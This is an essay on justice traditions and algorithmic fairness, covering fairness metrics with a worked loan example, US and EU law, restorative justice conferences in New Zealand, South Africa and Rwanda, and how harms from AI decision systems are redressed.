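# Ideas of justice across cultures and the design of fair algorithms outside the West

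## What fairness means in machine-learning research

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to define, measure and reduce unfair treatment by automated decision systems. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and many American courts to inform bail and parole decisions. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a programmer supplies records of past cases, such as borrowers and whether each one repaid, and the computer derives a rule for predicting new cases. Researchers mostly study how these systems distribute benefits and mistakes across groups such as races or sexes. Critics argue that this is only one of several questions about justice, that it came out of Western law and philosophy, and that people in other traditions may care first about repair, relationships or inherited rank.

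### Four kinds of justice

Distributive justice concerns who gets which benefits and burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry describes the usual setting, in which someone has goods to hand out, several people have claims on them, and the distributor needs a criterion, such as equality, desert or need. Aristotle thought that if there were too few flutes to go round, the best players should have them. A bank faces much the same problem when it decides whom to lend to.

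Procedural justice is the fairness of the process behind a decision, whatever the outcome. It concerns whether everyone faced the same rule and could present their case. Social psychologists have found that in many settings people care more about whether an institution treats them fairly than about the result they get.

Retributive justice means punishing wrongdoers as they deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Retributive Justice* (2014), its supporters hold that people who culpably do serious wrong deserve to suffer in proportion to that wrong, that it is right or good for a legitimate authority to impose the suffering, and that nobody may punish the innocent or punish wrongdoers more than they deserve.

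In restorative justice, the people harmed, those responsible and their community work out together how to repair the harm. The closest idea in the Western canon is what Aristotle's successors call corrective justice. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must return or replace it, even if Alice was richer than she deserved to be. But corrective justice concerns only Bill and Alice, and a judge can settle it with an order, whereas in restorative justice the two of them and the people around them agree on the terms of repair.

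Engineers have concentrated on how results are distributed, with some attention to process. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) examined 45 literature reviews of fairness in software engineering. All 45 defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, and 19 also defined it by how the decision is made. None defined it by what happens after a harm. The 25 papers they read from the human sciences discussed history, structural inequality and power much more.

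The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) did the most to shape modern thinking about distribution and procedure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined representatives who must agree on the basic rules of a society without knowing the race, sex, class or talents of the people they speak for. He called this the veil of ignorance, and argued that the representatives would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities of wealth and position only if the positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities do the most good for the worst-off.

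This last condition is the difference principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry illustrates with average incomes for three classes. In the first economy, every class averages 10,000. In the second, the classes average 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000, and in the third, 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. Rawls would pick the second because its poorest class has the highest income, although the third is much richer in total.

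Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure. The first guarantees a just result, as when the person who cuts a cake must take the last slice. The second, such as a criminal trial, tends to find a right answer but doesn't guarantee it. In the third, such as a coin toss to decide who kicks off, there is no right answer apart from the procedure. A credit model resembles a trial because there is a fact about who would repay, and the model often predicts it correctly.

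Rawls meant the difference principle to apply to a society's laws and institutions, "not to particular transactions or distributions". It therefore does not directly apply to one bank's lending model, and the formulas below are not his theory in mathematical form. He also said that he was working from ideas he found in the public culture of democracies, chiefly that citizens are free and equal and that society is cooperation on fair terms. A critic from another tradition could dispute those ideas. But Rawls did object to inherited hierarchy, calling fixed status by birth "particularly odious".

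### Three formulas and a loan example

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's decisions or errors between groups. Three recur throughout the literature. Below, A is the group a person belongs to (1 or 2), Y is the true outcome (1 if the person would repay a loan, 0 if not), and D is the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). Pr(D = 1 | A = 1) is the probability that someone in Group 1 is approved.

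- **Demographic parity**: each group is selected at the same rate. Pr(D = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 2).
- **Equal opportunity**: qualified members of each group are selected at the same rate. Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2).
- **Equalised odds**: the equal opportunity condition holds, and unqualified members are also selected at the same rate in each group. Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2).

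Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the last two their current names and argued for them over demographic parity. To illustrate their argument, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2 would repay it. One lender has a perfect predictor and approves exactly the people who would repay. Another has the same knowledge but insists on approving 45 people from each group, taking repayers first.

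| | Group 1 (60 repayers, 40 non-repayers) | Group 2 (30 repayers, 70 non-repayers) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor: approvals | 60 | 30 |
| Repayers approved | 60 of 60 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Non-repayers approved | 0 of 40 | 0 of 70 |
| Equal approvals: approvals | 45 | 45 |
| Repayers approved | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Non-repayers approved | 0 of 40 | 15 of 70 (about 21%) |

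The perfect predictor meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity. Equal approvals meet parity but fail both other conditions, because 15 people in Group 1 who would have repaid are denied loans, while 15 people in Group 2 get loans they will default on. Hardt and colleagues thought it odd to call the perfect predictor discriminatory, because its decisions match what people actually do. They also objected that parity would hold even if a lender approved 45 repayers from Group 1 and 45 non-repayers from Group 2. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on Group 2 and is more or less guessing.

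Supporters of parity distrust Y, the recorded outcome. If Group 2 repays less often because of past exclusion from jobs and schools, then a lender whose decisions accurately follow repayment will continue the effects of that exclusion. The record may also be wrong. A bank learns who repays only by lending, so if it has rarely lent to Group 2, it knows little about them. Equalised odds offers no protection here, because it treats the recorded outcome as the truth.

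The metric called equal opportunity differs from Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. Rawls wanted children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it to have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The metric covers only people who already qualify when the decision is made, so a lender could satisfy it even in a society where most of one group never had a chance to qualify.

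Real predictors make mistakes, which creates a different conflict. Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. Group 1 gets 56 approvals, of whom 48 repay, or about 86%. Group 2 gets 38 approvals, of whom 24 repay, or about 63%. Approved applicants in Group 1 are therefore more likely to repay than those in Group 2, and a loan officer who noticed this might well call the system biased in favour of Group 2.

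A dispute almost exactly like this one launched the modern field. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The program's defenders answered that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry recounts that computer scientists then proved that only a perfect predictor can meet both sides' standards if the groups reoffend at different recorded rates. Some scholars, including Green and Hu, think people have made too much of the proof, because it shows that certain statistics are incompatible, not that fairness is impossible. That seems right, but an engineer may still have to choose between those statistics.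 Members of the public also disagree about the choice, and country was the strongest influence on it when Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in China, France, Japan and the United States.

Hardt and colleagues call such metrics oblivious because they depend only on group, decision and outcome. An auditor can therefore calculate them even when a company will not reveal how its model works. But two situations that most people would judge quite differently can produce identical figures, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no oblivious metric can distinguish such situations.

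The auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. Deleting the group column from the data removes the means of checking for discrimination and usually leaves the discrimination in place, because the remaining columns contain proxies, which are recorded traits, such as surnames, that reveal group membership without naming it.

### Fairness of process, and the right to appeal

A smaller body of work focuses on procedure. One approach is to ask people which facts about them a system may use. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, did this for programs that predict crime. Related work measures the fairness of a process as the share of people who accept every one of its inputs. If a risk score used past convictions, a parent's convictions and home address, and 40 out of 100 people accepted all three, its fairness would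 be 40%.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) formally sets out several versions of the survey question. Researchers can ask whether an input is fair before people know what it does, whether it is fair if it makes predictions more accurate, or whether it is fair even if it widens the gap between groups. People may answer each version differently. Their answers also reflect their prejudices and may change as they learn more. The results depend on who is asked, too. A panel of Americans might not object to the use of surnames, while people in a country where a surname shows caste (a ranked social identity assigned at birth, found mainly in South Asia) might.

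*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) objects that approving a model's inputs does not show how the model uses them, and proposes checking whether the model applies the same logic to different groups. Researchers typically do this with feature attribution, a set of techniques that estimate how much each input pushed a decision up or down. If income drives approvals in Group 1 and home address drives them in Group 2, the process differs even if the approval rates are the same. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) argues that credit models can satisfy every constraint on outcomes and still have a hidden difference of this kind.

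Lawyers tend to find this view of fairness rather narrow. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that machine-learning researchers adopted the term "procedural fairness" but reduced it to questions about input features. In law, the term covers the institution around the decision: who oversees it, what care they took, and whether the person affected can challenge it. For one of the 15 repayers in Group 1 whom the lender seeking parity turned down, attribution scores are of little use unless she has recourse, a practical way to contest and correct the decision.

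European law goes furthest towards giving a person an explanation of an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can demand human intervention, state a view and contest the outcome. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a right to have the particular decision explained appears only in Recital 71, in the preamble, and scholars have argued for years about whether it binds anyone. The EU's newer AI Act is plainer, providing in Article 86 for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a listed high-risk system played in a decision.

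Article 22 is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that many automated decisions fall outside the rule because a person also takes part, and that the provision's predecessor was a dead letter. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap a little in a 2023 case about the German credit scorer SCHUFA by reading "decision" broadly. Even so, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest. An applicant who learns that her address counted against her may still not know whether the bank has the right address, or whom to tell if it doesn't.

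### American law in the formulas

The metrics are older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced them to the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment and, on fewer of these grounds, in federally funded programmes. Employers and universities relied heavily on aptitude tests, so the Act immediately raised the question of whether the tests were lawful. Psychologists and statisticians set about measuring whether the tests discriminated, mostly between black and white test-takers.

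Within about ten years, researchers studying test fairness had defined many of the criteria used today. In 1971 Richard Darlington briefly described a "starkly simple" criterion under which test scores have no correlation with group, a slightly weaker form of demographic parity. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined a fair test as one that selects the same share of capable people from each group, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues called equal opportunity in 2016. Petersen and Novick arrived at equalised odds in 1976 but did not recommend it, partly because they wrongly thought it could hold only if the groups succeeded at equal rates.

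The work then largely stopped. The criteria conflicted, and nobody had a way to choose between them. Robert Linn had warned in 1976 that "Values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. In 2001, Cole judged that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair, and that professional and public views of fairness were often at odds. This disagreement arose within one country, among people working under one statute, which should lower confidence that the same formulas will settle disagreements between countries.

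Machine-learning research also borrows, more directly, from US employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion, the US Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group much more than others, whatever the employer intended. Later federal guidelines added a rule of thumb that agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) applies this rule to *Griggs*, where the two selection rates were 6% and 58%, a ratio of about 10%.

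*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned the 80% rule of thumb into a test that a computer can run. In the loan example, the perfect predictor fails this test because it approves 30% of Group 2 and 60% of Group 1, a ratio of 50%.

In an American employment case, failing the four-fifths test would not settle the matter, because the employer could still plead business necessity. The guidelines also allow for small samples, and *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that courts prefer tests of statistical significance to the four-fifths ratio. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) states the objection in its title. Computer scientists adopted the 0.8 threshold without the hearing, the defence and the judge. When the metric is used in another country, the threshold applies without the institutions that made it tolerable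 in the United States.

American law also limits what engineers may do about a disparity. In 1981 the federal employment service began to rank test-takers by percentile within their own ethnic group. This practice, known as race-norming, became controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds can use a different cut-off score for each group, which looks uncomfortably similar to race-norming. The same adjustment might seem unremarkable in a country whose constitution permits quotas.

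The questions behind the group metrics, their protected categories and one of their thresholds come from the United States. The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, in the form researchers usually cite, are European. American law has an older, similar idea, due process, which is the constitutional guarantee of a fair hearing. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski has described the GDPR's rules as a version of "algorithmic due process".

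### Who writes the research

The best count of the field's authors comes from *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, July 2026), which analysed 692 papers on bias in AI, nearly all from 2015 onwards. First authors based in the United States wrote 48.7% of all the papers and 58.3% of those on general fairness, where researchers develop the definitions and methods then used in medicine and other applied areas.

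China came second overall with 51 first-authored papers, but produced only 1.3% of those in general fairness. India had 20, about 3% of the total and the most of any under-represented country. Low- and middle-income countries were also largely missing from international collaborations, and the most common pairing was the United States with Britain. Studies of public opinion have a similar slant. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) found 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms, 23 of which took place in the United States.

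Some of this imbalance comes from the method. Shrestha and colleagues searched databases that mostly index English-language work from richer countries, using terms such as "bias", "decision-making" and "artificial intelligence". This search would probably miss a Hindi article on errors in ration lists. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate gaps in the databases from gaps in research, though they doubt that wider coverage would reverse the pattern. The count also goes by where authors work, so an Indian researcher at Stanford counts as American even if she knows a lot about caste.

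Even if the figures are exactly right, they do not show that the definitions fail elsewhere, and Shrestha and colleagues say that their data do not directly establish this. A formula's origin does not determine whether it works, and equal opportunity is calculated the same way in Patna as in Pittsburgh. But in Patna the records may omit the group that matters, the measure of who is "qualified" may be worse, people may object to the comparison itself, or a refused applicant may have nowhere to appeal. Researchers who interviewed Indian experts made criticisms of this kind in 2021. Each criticism needs checking against a particular place and system, and a count of authors is mainly a reason to suspect that few people have done this.

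Shrestha and colleagues do cite one piece of direct evidence, their earlier work in Nepal, which found biases in language models that evaluation methods from elsewhere did not fully capture. That work covers one country and one type of system, and it is stronger evidence against imported test sets than against the three formulas.

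## Restorative justice and the repair of harm done by AI systems

Restorative justice begins with the people harmed by a wrong decision, whereas a fairness metric doesn't cover what happens after one. In the loan example, the lender who insists on equal approvals turns away 15 people who would have repaid. In the metric, they are part of a percentage. If the lender adjusts the model, next year's percentage improves, but those 15 people still have no loan.

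### Zehr's questions

The best-known version of restorative justice comes from Howard Zehr, an American criminologist and Mennonite who directed the first programme in the United States for meetings between victims and offenders. *Restorative Justice in Threes* lists its central questions: who has been hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs and put things right. A criminal court instead asks which rule was broken, who broke it and what that person deserves.

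Equal opportunity, by comparison, concerns only differences between groups. A welfare program that wrongly refuses 10% of eligible people in every group meets this standard, but answering Zehr's first question, "Who has been hurt?", would still mean listing everyone it wrongly refused. Zehr's questions can also leave differences between groups undetected. A woman who is refused a loan cannot tell from her own letter that the bank refuses people in her group twice as often as others, so someone has to compare the refusal rates.

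Work on AI tends to separate fairness from justice. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) uses "fairness" for how an employer distributes things, makes decisions and treats people, and "justice" for what the employer does after unfairness has occurred. The distinction is clear enough, but a company that adopts it can easily end up with engineers working on fairness while a separate complaints department handles justice.

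Zehr and Gohar (2003) spend much of the opening chapter of *The Little Book of Restorative Justice* correcting misunderstandings. They explain that victims do not have to forgive anyone. They also distinguish the process from mediation, which treats both sides as parties to a dispute, because the victim of a burglary is not in a dispute with the burglar. They welcome lower reoffending, but would hold meetings between victims and offenders even without it.

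### A family group conference in New Zealand

In 1989 New Zealand put restorative meetings at the centre of its youth justice system. The new law followed *Puao-te-ata-tu*, a report in which a Māori advisory committee had accused the welfare department of institutional racism. Oranga Tamariki's *Family group conferencing key milestones*, an official history by the country's children's ministry, stresses the idea that knowledge and strength lie within the whānau, or extended family. For a teenager who has, say, broken into a shop, a conference usually goes like this:

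1. The police refer the case to a youth justice coordinator, either before they lay a charge or after the teenager has told the Youth Court that he does not deny it.
2. The coordinator speaks separately to the family and the shopkeeper, explains the process, and asks where and when they want to meet and whether to open with a prayer.
3. At the meeting, a police officer reads out a summary of the facts. If the teenager denies them, the conference cannot deal with the offence and the case goes to court.
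4. The shopkeeper, or someone on her behalf, describes what the break-in did to her. The teenager can answer and apologise.
5. Everyone else leaves the room while the family talks in private and drafts a plan. It might include repayment, unpaid work, a curfew and a return to school.
6. The others come back, and the group argues over the plan until it agrees. If it can't agree, the police or the court decide what happens next.
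7. The coordinator writes up the plan, and people named in it check that the teenager carries it out. If he does, the matter normally ends without a conviction.

In its *Holding the youth justice family group conference policy*, the ministry, Oranga Tamariki, emphasises family participation, consensus, victims and keeping young people out of prosecution. For younger offenders, aged 10 to 13, the conference instead considers whether the child needs care and protection, according to UNAFEI, a United Nations institute that trains criminal justice officials.

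Step 5 is unusual because the people who will have to live with the plan write its first draft. The state remains involved throughout, though. Under the guidance in Oranga Tamariki's *Youth justice family group conferences*, the record of decisions is a legal document, and a teenager who ignores it can end up before a judge.

### A truth commission and village courts

This procedure suits one offence and perhaps a dozen people. South Africa and Rwanda had to deal with crimes on a national scale, and each gave up part of the model to do it.

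South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, under Archbishop Desmond Tutu, began hearings in 1996 on killings, torture and other grave abuses from the apartheid conflict between 1960 and 1994. More than 21,000 people gave statements, and roughly one in ten of them spoke at a public hearing. Perpetrators could get amnesty from prosecution and civil suits if they had acted for a political purpose and disclosed everything, but they did not have to apologise. Victims could oppose an application but not veto it. About 7,000 people applied, many of them ordinary prisoners, and the commission refused most of the applications.

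In a family group conference, the offender helps to repair the harm. Under South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, perpetrators disclosed what they had done and the government was supposed to compensate victims, which it did late and ungenerously. The commission recommended annual payments for six years, but in 2003 the government decided on a single payment of 30,000 rand to each recognised victim. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) note in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* that scholars still argue over whether the commission was restorative at all.

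After the 1994 genocide, Rwanda's prisons held more than 100,000 suspects, far more than its ordinary courts could try. The government turned to gacaca, a form of village hearing in which respected elders had settled quarrels over land, cattle and marriage. Between 2002 and 2012, about 12,000 new gacaca courts, with lay judges elected by their neighbours, heard close to two million cases. Suspects who confessed and named accomplices got shorter sentences and often served part of them as community work. Roughly two-thirds of the cases concerned looted or destroyed property, and the usual remedy in those cases was restitution.

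These gacaca courts could also send people to prison for decades, which the old hearings did not do. Defendants had no lawyers. Human Rights Watch, which observed the trials for years, reported in 2011 that some judges were corrupt, that some witnesses stayed silent out of fear, and that the courts did not try crimes by soldiers of the force that had ended the genocide and taken power. Gacaca is the best evidence that a country can hold local hearings in enormous numbers, but it also shows how quickly legal safeguards can be lost in the process.

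### What the trials found

Conferencing has better evidence behind it than most criminal justice reforms because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. In these trials, chance decides which cases get a conference, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the conference.

*Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials of these conferences from Australia, Britain and the United States, with 1,880 offenders. Over two years, offenders assigned to a conference reoffended less often, by 0.155 standard deviations, which is a small effect (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). Nine of the ten trials found less reoffending, although only one result was statistically significant on its own. In the seven British trials, the value of the crimes prevented was between 3.7 and 8.1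 times the cost of the conferences.

The offenders and victims in all ten trials had agreed to meet before the random draw, so the result applies only to people willing to take part. The reviewers were also involved in the trials. Sherman wrote the original designs for all ten, but independent researchers evaluated eight of them, and those eight had better results than the other two.

The evidence is less encouraging for young offenders. Cochrane's *Restorative justice conferencing for reducing recidivism in young offenders*, a 2013 review of four trials with 1,447 participants, found no difference in the odds of rearrest (odds ratio 1.00), but the confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.71 was wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. The review rated the quality of the trials as low.

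A newer trial found a much larger effect. In *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024) studied 143 people aged 13 to 17 in San Francisco who faced felony charges such as burglary or assault. Of these, 99 were randomly assigned to a programme called Make-it-Right and 44 to ordinary prosecution. Within six months, 43% of the prosecuted group had been arrested again, and the programme group's rate was 19 percentage points lower. After four years, 83% of the prosecuted group had been arrested again, and the gap had grown to 27 points. These gaps appeared even though only 53% of those offered the programme completed it.

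The sample is small, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the conference from that of avoiding prosecution, because teenagers who finished the programme had the conference and were not prosecuted. Shem-Tov and colleagues cite research in which simply not prosecuting people reduced later offending. Some of the 27-point difference may therefore come from avoiding court rather than from the apology.

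If Zehr is right about the purpose of restorative justice, what victims report matters more than rearrests. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest figures for the two trials in Canberra.

| Victims in the Canberra trials | Assigned to court | Assigned to a conference |
|---|---|---|
| Received an apology | 19% | 72% |
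| Satisfied with how the system handled the case | 46% | 60% |
| Expected the offender to target them again | 18% | 5% |
| Would harm the offender given the chance (victims of violence) | 45% | 9% |

The trials randomised cases or offenders, and the researchers then interviewed whichever victims they could reach, so these comparisons are weaker than those for reoffending. Still, the differences in apologies and in the wish for revenge are very large. Few of the victims who wanted payment received any, whether they were assigned to a conference (16%) or to court (12%). Victims who expected a conference and never got one were among the most dissatisfied.

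### Is restorative justice the non-Western tradition?

Writers on AI and culture often present restorative justice as the form of justice non-Western societies used before Western courts arrived. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* describes the practice as rooted in the dispute resolution of Indigenous cultures. Sherman and colleagues call it a new name for customs thousands of years old, and describe the family group conference as a "traditional Maori practice". If this account were true, a designer in Kenya or India would have a ready-made alternative to fairness metrics.

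In 1999 John Braithwaite, the Australian criminologist whose work inspired the conferences in those ten trials, made the boldest version of this claim. He argued that restorative justice had been the dominant model of criminal justice for most of human history and for all the world's peoples. He cited ancient Arab, Greek and Roman customs of compensation even for killing, the assemblies of the Germanic peoples, and Hindu, Buddhist and Confucian traditions. In his account, Europe turned away from restorative justice when medieval kings began to treat crime as an offence against themselves. Much of this history is European, so even if Braithwaite is right, he is contrasting older and newer forms of justice that have both existed in the West.

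In *Restorative Justice: The Real Story* (2002), Kathleen Daly, a criminologist who studied youth conferences in South Australia, called the idea that restorative justice revives older customs an origin myth. She argued that advocates had chosen the gentler customs from a long and varied record and left out the banishments, beatings and killings. She thought they mostly wanted to present the new practice as a return to tradition, not to write history. She described modern conferencing as a combination of white, bureaucratic justice and informal methods, some of which may be non-Western.

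In 1988 the Māori lawyer Moana Jackson proposed a separate Māori justice system, and the government refused. Māori instead got the family group conference, which the state designed, funds and staffs, and in which police and officials hold considerable power. The Māori criminologist Juan Tauri argues that the state took some pieces of Māori custom it found acceptable, fitted them into its own process and presented the result as a concession to Māori demands. Consultants later sold the conference abroad as an Indigenous product, including to the governments of countries with their own Indigenous peoples, such as Canada.

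The details of the trials fit Daly and Tauri's views better than Braithwaite's. The same trainer prepared the facilitators, most of them police officers, for all ten trials. In the Canberra trial of property crime by juveniles, which included many Aboriginal offenders, Sherman and colleagues report that conferencing was "extremely toxic" for that group, with reoffending more than 200% higher than before. This result would be surprising if conferencing were simply Indigenous justice under a new name, though one subgroup in one trial is too little evidence for a broad conclusion.

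Several accounts trace restorative justice to traditions outside the West. Tutu called it characteristic of "traditional African jurisprudence" and linked it to ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which a person becomes fully a person through relations with others. Zehr and Gohar date the modern movement to Mennonite experiments in Ontario and Indiana in the 1970s, but also acknowledge a special debt to the Native peoples of North America and New Zealand and say its roots are "as old as human history". In its restorative justice toolkit, AFSC (2026), an American Quaker organisation, accepts the Indigenous influence but warns that these practices belong to living communities and that outsiders should not borrow them "without responsibility".

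Ali Gohar, who spent years working with Afghan refugees in Pakistan, added comments to Zehr's text for readers there. He sees promise in the jirga, the assembly of elders among Pashtuns, and in the panchayat, the South Asian village council. But he notes that elders may set an offender's obligations even if the offender does not accept them, which Zehr's model would not allow. Some jirgas have also reconciled feuding families by giving a girl from the killer's family in marriage to the victim's, a custom known as *swara* that harms the girl and that Pakistan has outlawed.

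A ministry would have to ask residents whether they want a restorative process, including those who don't normally speak at the village council. It can't assume they want one just because it is supposedly part of their tradition.

### What happens after an AI system does harm

So far, most responses to harm from AI look nothing like a restorative conference. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public record of controversies involving AI and automation. They chose the 671 that had led to a tangible response, such as a refund or a redesign. From a random sample of 200 of these, they identified ten kinds of response, which they grouped under four goals. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to label which responses had occurred in each incident and who had started them, based on the incident's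 summary and linked news articles.

| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses counted, with number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statements by those responsible (541), public outcry (95) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigations (357), lawsuits (176) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, charges and dismissals (114), compensation (65) |
| Reform | 28% | Removals and recalls (121), design changes (112), new laws or policies (79), permanent withdrawal (47) |

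The table makes the companies look better than it should, because "acknowledgement" includes denials and "remedy" includes fines, which usually go to the state. For example, Tesla answered a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that pointed to driver error, and this counted as acknowledgement. Compensation, the only response that gave money or goods to the people harmed, occurred in 6% of incidents. In one good example, a background-check company provided $10.5 million in relief to people whose reports were inaccurate. Even when people were compensated, the company or the lawyers generally decided the terms, and Xiao and colleagues found almost no sign that anyone had consulted the people affected.

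Xiao and colleagues checked the model against human coders on 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response. The model was right 87% of the time about whether a response had occurred and 79% of the time about who was behind it. For compensation, it was right in 16 of 20 incidents. That error rate could noticeably change the 6% figure for compensation. The paper's discussion also gives slightly different totals from its results, with 7% for compensation and 22% for reform. But it would take a great many errors to close the gap between 541 public statements and 65 payments.

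A bigger worry is that the repository relies mainly on news coverage, so it over-represents famous companies and dramatic failures. It leaves out private settlements and quiet fixes, which makes the response to harm look worse than it is. Other omissions probably make the response look better than it is. When a benefits system drops a family in a village that no journalist visits, the repository has no entry and the family very likely gets no compensation. The figures therefore describe what follows when an AI harm makes the news, and can't give a rate for all harms, least of all in countries with little press coverage of technology.

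Some researchers have tried to build the missing step, mostly for abuse on social media. Leslie and colleagues describe a proposal by Niloufar Salehi, who noticed that moderators ask what content someone has reported, whether it breaks the rules and whether to remove it. She suggested they ask Zehr's questions instead. Since then, programmers have created ApoloBot, which helps people apologise to each other on the chat platform Discord, and Keeper, which supports restorative discussions online.

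*SnuggleSense* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) may be the best-tested tool. It takes people who have suffered online abuse through the preparation that a facilitator would normally do before a restorative justice conference. Users describe what happened, how it felt and what they need, then see steps that people in similar situations chose, and arrange their own plan on a timeline. In a controlled experiment, each participant made one plan with the tool and one by writing it out. Participants rated the tool significantly better at helping them make sense of the harm.

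That result about planning is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone carried out the plans, that abusers made amends or that participants felt better a month later. These cases also involve human abusers, whereas a family that loses its benefits because of a welfare database has no obvious person to face.

### A family struck off the ration list

In a hypothetical case, a state gives subsidised grain to poor families, and a program compares the ration list with other government records to find fraud. Each of two groups has 10,000 eligible families. The program wrongly removes 200 families from Group 1 and 600 from Group 2, because clerks have often spelled Group 2's names inconsistently across records.

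An auditor would see that the system fails equal opportunity, since 98% of eligible families in Group 1 keep their grain but only 94% in Group 2 do. Engineers adjust the matching rule until it wrongly removes 300 families from each group. This closes the gap and reduces the total number of errors from 800 to 600. But 100 more families in Group 1 lose their grain than before, and the correction doesn't require anyone to contact the 800 families who were wrongly removed before it.

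One of the 800 is a couple with three children who were entitled to 25 kilograms of grain a month. It took them four months to get anyone to look at their case. By then they had missed 100 kilograms and owed money to a shopkeeper. Their neighbours had also concluded they were cheats, because the government had announced that it was removing cheats.

A restorative process would start by putting the family back on the list, since nobody should have to negotiate while hungry. A facilitator from outside the ration office would first talk to the family alone, then to the official who approved the removals and the firm that supplied the program. At the meeting the family would describe the four months, then withdraw, as in New Zealand, and return with a plan. The family might ask for the missing grain or its value in cash, the interest on the debt, a public notice that it had never cheated, and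 a rule that the office must visit a household before removing it. Someone would check three months later whether all this had happened.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of redress for harm from AI, helps to sort these demands. Putting the name back stops the harm. Delivering the grain tries to return the family to where it was, and paying for the debt and the humiliation compensates for what nobody can return. The home visit is meant to prevent further harm. The paper adds that redress depends on whether the remedy is possible and whether the necessary people agree to it or can be compelled. A local officer may be sorry but have no power to change an entry in a central database, so someone who has that power needs to take part.

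Although software cannot be sorry, the people who chose the program, set its threshold and signed the list of removals can apologise. Getting them to admit responsibility is harder. The firm will blame the records, the office will blame the firm, and lawyers will advise both to say nothing. A conference in New Zealand cannot deal with an offence that the teenager denies, and the office would block this process in the same way if it denied everything. A law could make the ration office answerable for every wrongful removal, whoever caused it. That would get the family its grain, though an apology required by law may not mean much to them.

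The research on conferencing hasn't tested anything quite like this either. The offenders in those studies were individuals who accepted responsibility for a crime. Sherman and colleagues left out trials without a personal victim, partly because they thought the emotional force of a conference comes from an offender facing someone he has hurt. A conference in which a civil servant reads out a prepared statement may lack that force.

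In San Francisco, the coordinator held three or four meetings with each teenager before the conference, and more with the victim. At that rate, 800 families would need several thousand meetings, and a national program might make a million mistakes. But most of what the families need doesn't require a meeting. The office could restore and repay every household it identifies, without waiting for complaints, and hold conferences only for those who ask. Or a village could hear all its cases in a day, much as India's social audits let residents check official records in public. Rwanda handled far more cases, but it did so by giving up protections that a family facing its own ration officer would want to keep. A ministry that promises meetings it can't staff may leave people angrier than if it had promised nothing, as happened with the Canberra victims.

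The auditor's figures and the family's account also complement each other. The meeting may reveal that a clerk spelled the mother's name two ways. An engineer can then search the whole list for the same mistake and find affected families who never complained.

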